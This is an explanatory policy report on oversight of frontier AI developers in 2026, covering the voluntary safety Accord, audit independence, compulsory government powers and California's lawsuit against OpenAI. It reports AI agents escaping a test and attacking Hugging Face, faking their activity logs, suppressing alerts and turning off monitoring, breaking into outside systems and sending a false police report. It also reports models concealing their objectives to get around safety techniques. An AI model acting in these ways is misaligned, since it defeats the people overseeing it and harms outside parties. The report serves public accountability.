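Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. It sets out four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

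- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
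- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees this work and receives reports from the staff, auditors and evaluators.

The promise on hacking is broader than anything in SB 53. It applies during training and regardless of the amount of damage, so it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt.

The internal team may be the hardest layer for an outsider to judge. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in. A company can have a capable safety team and still release a model over the team's objections. To be useful, the team needs the power to delay a test or a release. The Accord gives it a general duty to fix problems but doesn't mention that power.

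The Accord is a set of recommendations that the signers have agreed to follow. It says that companies "should" establish the four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Free Press Journal describes the layers as mandatory. Trump called the agreement morally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditor reports to the company's board and has no duty to publish the findings or send them to the government.

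A large frontier developer could make its promises enforceable under SB 53 by writing the four layers into its safety framework. But California doesn't require this, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against it.

### The December timetable

The Accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, and agreed to the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House statement.

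| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

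Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have no common deadline for putting all of the controls into operation. They only have to announce by the end of December how and when they will do so, and each can presumably set its own schedule.

The order of the dates is also a problem. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The board committee might meet to review compliance with those standards on January 31, the day they are due. By then, an auditor hired on December 31 would have had a month to learn how the company works and would probably have nothing to report. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold that meeting.

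Outsiders will be able to check one of the five items easily, because on January 1 anyone can look up which companies have published a plan. A company that hasn't hired an auditor could stay quiet about it, unless the White House asks and publishes the answer.

### Arguments for and against self-policing

The best argument for the Accord is speed. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and they are supposed to have auditors in place a full year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. Passing a law would have taken much longer, and a court challenge could have delayed it further.

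Companies also know their systems best. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. This argument has some merit against controls on training, because a regulator could easily require a method that stops working with the next model. But it is a poor reason to avoid outside audits, which the companies themselves agreed to have.

Supporters also see the Accord as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and the text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which lawmakers could later adopt. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the agreement in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions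 unanswered.

A voluntary standard may not lead to a law. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. The 2023 promises were also supposed to last only until regulation replaced them.

Critics object that each company decides what its controls should do, then hires and pays the people who check them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Developers bear some of the consequences too, since private plaintiffs and California have sued OpenAI over the break-in. But a company's losses in court are likely to be far smaller than the damage from a catastrophe, and no lawsuit could fully compensate the victims.

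Some large companies want stricter rules as well. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes testing by the company, testing by qualified outsiders and, for the most advanced models, mandatory government testing before release. Microsoft compares AI development to a race "being run without rules", which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Accord already provides them.

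### What makes an audit independent

A company can hire an outside firm and still control what the firm finds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes two ways this can happen. In one, the developer and evaluator agree on a narrow set of questions, the evaluator tests only those, and customers read the favorable report as an endorsement of the whole system. In the other, the evaluator judges controls it helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would profit from stricter requirements for assessors, but the problem is real and much older than AI.

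The most obvious conflict of interest arises when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and the client can look for a more agreeable firm. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that measured this effect at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had other inspectors recheck some of the readings, and later added bonuses for accuracy.

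Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. Model safety is also much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so a lenient AI auditor would have more room to excuse a bad result.

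American financial audits show that a company can pay its auditor if someone else oversees the auditor. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other work than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but an auditor who ignores fraud now risks being caught by an inspector, whereas AI auditing has no such board.

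Access matters as much as money in an audit. An auditor who reads only policies can confirm that a company has a rule against giving agents unmonitored internet access. To learn whether staff follow the rule, the auditor needs activity logs, interviews with engineers and perhaps the model itself. Desai points out that audits also require two kinds of skill. Technical evaluators know how models behave under attack, while traditional auditors know how to test whether an organization follows its procedures, and neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

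The auditor also needs a standard that the company can't interpret in its own favor. "Is this model safe?" is too vague to audit. An auditor can check whether two people approved every change to the monitoring system in 2026, but a company could fully meet that requirement and still have a useless monitor.

Finally, someone other than management has to see the audit results. A board can order changes, a regulator can impose penalties, and customers can switch to another company, but only if they receive the report. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and important findings so that readers know what the auditor examined and what it left out.

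### Audits under the Accord and state law

The Accord does badly on most of these points. Companies hire their own auditors, and the text doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, as Desai warns.

The phrase "operating as intended" is an even bigger weakness, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to read one in a hundred of its agents' activity logs. If the monitor reliably does so, it is operating as intended, and an auditor could approve it even though it misses 99% of the logs. The minimum standards due in January could fix this if they are demanding and the same for every signer, but they will fix very little if each company writes its own.

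Sending the report to independent directors is a safeguard, since they can overrule executives. This safeguard is weaker where one person controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board.

Illinois will do better from 2028, because SB 315 will legally require large developers to arrange an annual independent audit. The auditor will see unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in redacted form. Of the three state laws, only the Illinois one creates a verified obligation. However, because the developer must arrange the audit, the law suggests that the developer will also choose and pay the auditor. Access to an unredacted framework also doesn't by itself let the auditor examine a model or its logs.

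In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have asked OpenAI's staff how they had interpreted the framework before the release, checked the records, and reported whether the required safeguards were in place. But OpenAI released the model in February, and a yearly audit might not have examined that decision until months later, when many people were already using the model. Even an annual audit that finds a company broke its own rules can't show that those rules were good enough.

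Licensing verification bodies is an attempt to ensure that someone checks the auditors. State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed this for California in SB 813 in 2025. Under an early version of the bill, the attorney general would have approved private organizations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them, and could have withdrawn approval from organizations that did this badly. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

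The license would have given verifiers a reason to be strict, because a careless one could lose its business. But if developers could choose among several verifiers, they would have had a reason to pick the most lenient. The protection from lawsuits would have made a lenient certificate even more valuable. Credit rating agencies faced the same pressure to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The Legislature did not enact SB 813 in 2025, the year it passed SB 53, so California has neither licensed verifiers nor required audits.

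### An outside inquiry on the company's terms

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can learn when a company voluntarily lets them investigate. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which weakened the argument that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident to California. METR also published its results, which the Accord's auditors don't have to do.

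METR has generally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits from them. It therefore has less to lose from an unfavorable report than a firm that depends on audit fees. But it relies on companies' goodwill for access, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse the next request.

OpenAI set the terms of METR's inquiry, which affected the kind of answers the inquiry could provide. METR concentrated on how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. A full audit would also have examined who approved the test with the filters turned off, what managers did about the irregular activity they had detected in May, and whether the company followed its own framework. About a month after METR's report, the public learned of the staff's earlier warnings through the emails in The New York Times.

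METR investigated one event after the damage was done, so its work shouldn't be faulted for not being an audit. But California couldn't have ordered the inquiry under SB 53 if OpenAI had refused. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would have outside evaluators work within the companies, which would make access less dependent on a developer's consent.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Companies sometimes tell the government about serious dangers when no law requires it. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods so that criminals couldn't use them.

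SB 53 almost certainly didn't require either company to report the findings as a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, and neither company described a loss of control or a model that deceived its developer. The 2023 executive order might have led the companies to report the findings, since it covered tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws. But a mathematical weakness in an algorithm isn't quite the same as a software flaw, and a quarterly report could have arrived months late.

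The voluntary disclosure seems to have worked well. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. The Jerusalem Post reports that at the December 3 meeting on the Accord, officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. So the public doesn't have to rely on the companies' word alone, even though it can't see the evidence.

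The government still couldn't necessarily control what the companies did next. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

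Companies can't be expected to be as candid about every danger. Anthropic and OpenAI had found a flaw in other people's algorithms, and the discovery made their models look impressive. Both companies also rely on encryption, so they had good reason to want the government's help. A company that finds a flaw in its own safeguards has much less to gain from reporting it. The hijacking of the German website, for example, became public only through Reuters.

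## What agencies and attorneys general can compel

Several federal agencies and the state attorneys general can sometimes demand information that they suspect a company is withholding, and a court can punish the company if it refuses.

These compulsory powers take several forms. A subpoena orders a person or company to hand over documents or testify. An information order requires a company to answer written questions. A license condition is a duty attached to a permission, such as reporting how foreign customers use a product. In a lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other under a judge's supervision.

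A standing duty to report applies even when no one has complained or asked. If parents complain that a chatbot encouraged their son to hurt himself, the attorney general can subpoena the company's records on self-harm, but probably won't think to ask whether its next model can help design a virus. Under a standing duty, the company would have to report its tests for that ability anyway, and officials could use the report to decide what to ask next.

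Officials mostly use the powers below after something has gone wrong, against one company at a time, and much of what they collect stays confidential.

| Power | Whom it reaches | What it can produce | Who normally sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act survey | Any company, for purposes tied to national defense | Answers, records, inspections | Federal officials |
| Federal Trade Commission order | Most businesses | Written answers and documents | The commission; sometimes the public, in a summary |
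| Securities law | Companies that sell shares to the public | Risks that matter to investors | The public |
| Export controls | Anyone who exports controlled technology | Records, license applications, a halt to foreign access | Federal officials |
| Government contract | Companies that sell to the government | Whatever the contract requires | The agency that signed it |
| State subpoena | Companies doing business in the state | Documents and testimony | The attorney general, until a case reaches court |
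| Lawsuit | The parties and their witnesses | Documents, sworn answers, testimony | The parties; the public sees what they file in court, unless a judge seals it |

CAISI has none of these powers. If a developer refuses to provide a model, CAISI can't subpoena the model or fine the developer.

### Defense Production Act surveys

The clause that Biden used for the 2023 reporting requirement still gives the federal government its broadest power to question AI developers. Officials can enforce it by subpoena, and anyone who willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so prison is the more serious threat. The Commerce Department's January 2024 survey is the clearest example of officials using this power on AI companies.

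Commerce could ask much better questions in a new survey than those in the first. For example, it could ask every frontier developer how many times its agents had escaped from a test in the past year, who noticed, and how long it took them to notice. A single survey would also be easier to defend in court than the quarterly reports proposed in 2024.

Mehra argues for a narrow reading of the Act, but some of the history in the brief helps the government. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, Congress expanded the Act's definition of national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, which covers computer systems as well as physical ones. Questions about whether a model can break into a power grid fit that definition well, unlike questions about whether it discriminates against job applicants.

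This power, like most of the Act, also expires unless Congress renews it every few years. Mehra noted in January 2025 that a fight over its scope had already begun.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive their customers. If a developer falsely advertised that it tests every model in a sealed environment, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Like California's rule on safety frameworks, this power is weak against companies that promise little. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can get an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates it.

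The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from users' attention, and what they tell users and parents about the risks.

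Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act is probably the most useful federal power that officials have barely used on catastrophic risk. It lets the commission require a company to answer questions about its conduct, practices and management. That is broad enough to cover tests of whether the company's AI models could help with hacking or biological weapons, and the commission can ask before anyone has been hurt.

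Federal Trade Commission inquiries can be slow. In January 2024 the commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their AI investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. If a report on a model's dangers took that long, the developer would already have replaced the model. The commission also can't publish trade secrets, so outsiders see a summary rather than the companies' answers.

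Whether the commission uses these powers depends on who runs it. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC investigations to make sure they didn't unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the commission set aside an order against Rytr, a company it had accused of offering an AI writing tool that produced fake reviews.

Other federal rules can make lenders and employers explain decisions about particular people, but they don't reveal what a frontier model can do.

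### What companies must tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks that would matter to a buyer. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, published on October 26, 2026. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, generally without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them, so lawyers check it closely. But the government doesn't vouch for the contents. The cover page states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

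The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Some of it covers the same ground as the confidential summaries California collects on internal use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic warned that misaligned behavior, which conflicts with what the developer intended, could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure the problem "may decline as a result". It warned that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover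 a catastrophic AI incident.

Most of these admissions describe what could happen without giving a probability. A careful lawyer would include the same warning whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million. Nolan reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating model alignment as an ordinary business problem. Nolan suggests that the risk disclosures may be the wildest ever from a company going public. Both can be right, since the disclosures can be extraordinary for a prospectus and still be mild compared with what the company's leaders have said in public.

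*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for saying little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Securities law doesn't require one because it protects people who buy shares, so a danger to the public matters only if it could also cost shareholders money. A privately held developer doesn't have to publish a prospectus at all.

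### The June 2026 export directive

Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including by requiring a license and attaching conditions to it. The department can also demand an exporter's records. Under long-standing rules, giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States.

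The Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic on June 12, 2026. It directed the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026) reports that Anthropic obeyed but disputed the government's reasons. To be sure of complying, the company cut off both models for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

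The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the directive as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed the executive order with the clause against mandatory licensing. That clause doesn't limit other laws, and officials used one of them to stop two models within a day.

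The directive was much weaker as a source of information. It required Anthropic to stop doing something, and the company had a strong reason to answer officials' questions so that it could resume. The government may have learned a great deal this way, but the public accounts don't include any test results. The directive also applied to two named models and did not require other developers to report similar ones.

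Export controls would also be hard to apply to a model that only American staff can use, because nobody is exporting it. They help little once a developer has posted a model's weights for anyone to download.

### Conditions in government contracts

The federal government is a large customer, and it can refuse to buy from a company that won't answer its questions. A contract could require a developer to hand over test results, report incidents within a day, or let officials inspect its monitoring. Under the False Claims Act, a developer that lied about these things to get paid could owe three times what the government lost.

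Agencies have asked for far less than they could. In a December 2025 memo, the White House budget office told them to obtain basic documents from vendors of language models, such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card or system card. Most large developers already publish these.

The best-known contract dispute was about how the military could use a model, not what the developer had to disclose. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Nolan, the company had refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. But a divided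 appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute shows that the government can put heavy pressure on a developer through its purchases. It also shows a weakness of relying on contracts for oversight, because an agency that loses access to a company's products also loses whatever information the contract provided. Developers that don't sell to the government have no such contract requiring them to provide information.

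### State penalties

A state can fine a developer that breaks its frontier AI law. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). Only the attorney general can seek the fine.

The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is small for the companies that would have to pay it. A large frontier developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of that. The share is much smaller for the biggest developers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

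New York and Illinois set higher penalties for repeat violations. New York's maximum for these is $3 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and about what Anthropic would earn in 24 minutes.

Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a public finding that a company broke a safety law could drive away customers. Still, if money were all that mattered, a company would readily choose a fine over a month's delay to a major release. SB 53's penalty section also doesn't provide for court orders requiring a company to change how it tests its models. California has turned to older laws for such orders.

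### OpenAI's agreement with California

Charity law gave California some of its influence over OpenAI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the state's attorney general is responsible for ensuring that charities in California use their assets for their stated purposes. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* describes how a coalition of nonprofits pressed Attorney General Rob Bonta to use this authority when OpenAI wanted to restructure.

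In October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in exchange for a binding agreement that included safety and security commitments. One was to keep an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarizing Politico's reporting. The committee can halt a release. Delaware's attorney general, who oversees OpenAI because it is incorporated there, also negotiated conditions.

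The agreement is stronger than a voluntary commitment because the state can go to court if OpenAI breaks it. But the committee works inside OpenAI, and reviewing a model before release would not necessarily prevent a break-in like the one in July 2026, which began during a test. California also can't easily get the same terms from other developers. Bonta had bargaining power because OpenAI needed approval to change its structure, and a developer that was never a charity doesn't need that approval.

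### The investigation of OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His office said in its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Cease and colleagues had reported in late 2025 that Bonta was already planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

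Other states were less forceful. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A public demand has no legal force unless a state follows it with a subpoena or a lawsuit.

OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. No state law had required OpenAI to report them, and officials learned the total only because they were already investigating one that had become famous.

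The investigation also showed how a company can limit what it hands over. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents, and that it refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it said that it had published a technical report and an independent one, had notified the affected organizations, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

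OpenAI rightly says it published more than the law required, but its reports covered the incidents it chose to discuss. Without details of the others, officials can't tell whether the 80 incidents were mostly harmless, such as an agent opening a website it shouldn't have, or included more attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The first page of the complaint cites two laws, and neither is SB 53.

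The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed their safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

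The second is California's law on public nuisances, which interfere with a right that a whole community shares. Factories that pollute a river are a traditional example. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and wants a judge to order the company to remove the danger.

Neither claim depends on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. This helps the state a lot, because its own emergency office had concluded that it didn't meet SB 53's threshold. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so SB 53 could still become relevant.

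The claim about misleading statements looks stronger than the nuisance claim. A court can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what its records show. Nuisance law is much less settled when the threat comes from a company's products or research. California's courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply that state's nuisance law to an opioid manufacturer.

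OpenAI could also argue that it has already fixed the problem, since it says it has strengthened its testing environments and monitoring. Bonta can respond by pointing to OpenAI's disclosure in early October, more than two months after the attack, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. The complaint cites that disclosure, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

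Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, return money it obtained improperly, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single fine under SB 53. If the court counted each customer who received a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The second way of counting has some precedent. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

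### The other lawsuits

Florida sued first, on June 1, before the Hugging Face break-in. Its case against OpenAI is about ChatGPT's effects on users and the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. Florida wants a court order against the company's practices, damages, and up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable, which could make executives at other companies more careful about what they approve.

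OpenAI also faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to some users becoming delusional, killing themselves or committing violent crimes, as Smalley reports.

These cases could reveal a lot about how OpenAI tests a product that hundreds of millions of people use. They are less likely to reveal much about catastrophic risk, because a plaintiff suing over a chatbot's conversations has little reason to ask about biological weapons, and OpenAI could object that such questions are irrelevant.

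One private suit goes much further. In November, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they can't reliably control. Their examples include agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

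The nonprofits had no power to subpoena anyone before suing, so they relied on news reports and the companies' own words. They quote Anthropic's warning about insurance as evidence that the company knows how much damage its technology could do. A disclosure written to protect Anthropic from its shareholders can therefore help other people sue it. But private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, while the attorney general does not. The nonprofits may find it hard to show such a loss, and if a judge dismisses the case early, they might never see any internal documents.

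### What discovery could reveal, and when

Before a trial, each side in a lawsuit can make the other produce documents, answer written questions under oath and provide witnesses for questioning. This process, called discovery, can go much deeper than the answers OpenAI has given so far. Bonta's lawyers could ask for:

- records of each of the 80 or more losses of control, including the agents' activity logs
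- messages about the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May
- the names of the people who approved testing without the usual filters, and what they knew about the risks
- staff warnings about security, and managers' replies
- drafts of the public statements that Bonta calls misleading

Drafts and internal messages are especially valuable because employees didn't write them for regulators. An engineer's message from the night of an incident may show what the staff believed about the company's testing, which may differ from what the company wants readers of its safety framework to believe.

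In California, a plaintiff can usually request documents ten days after serving the defendant, which then has 30 days to respond. If Bonta served OpenAI on the day of filing and asked for documents as soon as possible, the first responses would be due in late December 2026. Discovery is much slower in real cases. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case, object to requests as too broad, and claim that some messages are confidential advice from lawyers, and a judge may take months to settle these disputes.

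Much of the evidence may also stay secret. Companies routinely get protective orders, which bar the other side from sharing sensitive documents. OpenAI would have a good argument for one, because a detailed account of how agents escaped from its sandbox could help other agents do the same. Documents that the parties file with important motions or use at trial are normally public unless a judge seals them, but these are usually a small part of what the parties exchange. If the case settles before trial, the public may see very little.

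A state can insist on publication as part of a settlement. Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in August 1994, and in May 1998 the companies agreed to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. The documents showed what the companies had known about the dangers of smoking. If California's case took as long, OpenAI's documents would become public in the summer of 2030.

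## Fairness, rights and data: the ethics side of disclosure

Many people want information about AI for reasons other than catastrophic risk. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether software scored the application and what data the software used. A researcher may want to know whether a hospital's algorithm works as well for Black patients as for white ones, and a voter may want to know where the government uses AI. One kind of disclosure can't serve all of them. A letter to the loan applicant wouldn't help the researcher, who needs error rates for thousands of patients.

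The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do little for people harmed by discrimination, manipulation or privacy violations, because the laws are about catastrophic risk. Suppose a thousand employers used the same model, and it rejected qualified applicants over 50 twice as often as younger ones. That would do a great deal of harm without injuring anyone or damaging any property, so the developer wouldn't have to address it in a safety framework or report it as a critical safety incident. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes a chatbot that manipulates lonely people into spending money and a model that reveals someone's medical history.

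The EU's AI Act is broader because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. A developer may therefore have to consider harms under the Act that it can leave out of its California filings.

### Federal agencies' own use of AI

Federal agencies publish inventories of the ways they use AI. Trump first ordered this in December 2020. In December 2022, Congress made the inventories a legal requirement for five years, so revoking the 2023 order didn't end them. In the 2024 round, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses. The inventories leave out the intelligence agencies and most military uses, which include some of the most sensitive systems.

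In March 2024, the White House budget office required federal agencies to assess the likely impact of AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety, and to test them in realistic conditions. If a system could affect people's rights, the agency also had to check it for discrimination, notify people when it contributed to a decision against them, and give them a way to appeal. An agency that couldn't meet these minimum practices had to stop using the system or get a waiver from a senior official.

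The budget office replaced that memo in April 2025. Agencies must still publish inventories. Before using "high-impact" AI, they must test it and assess its effects on civil rights and privacy. They must also monitor the results and offer human review or an appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply. But the new memo dropped the separate duties to reduce discrimination and to notify the people affected. The appeal is much less useful without notice, because a veteran who doesn't know that an algorithm helped decide a benefits claim is unlikely to ask a person to review the decision. Both memos are instructions to agencies, so members of the public can't sue to enforce them.

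### Health, credit and hiring

Hospitals have a federal right to information about some of the AI in their software, but they are about to lose it. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. These include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, its known risks, and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Regulators call this set of facts an AI model card, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

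In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the model card requirement. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The first reason is weak because the requirement had been in effect for less than a year, which is too little time to learn whether better information leads hospitals to choose better tools.

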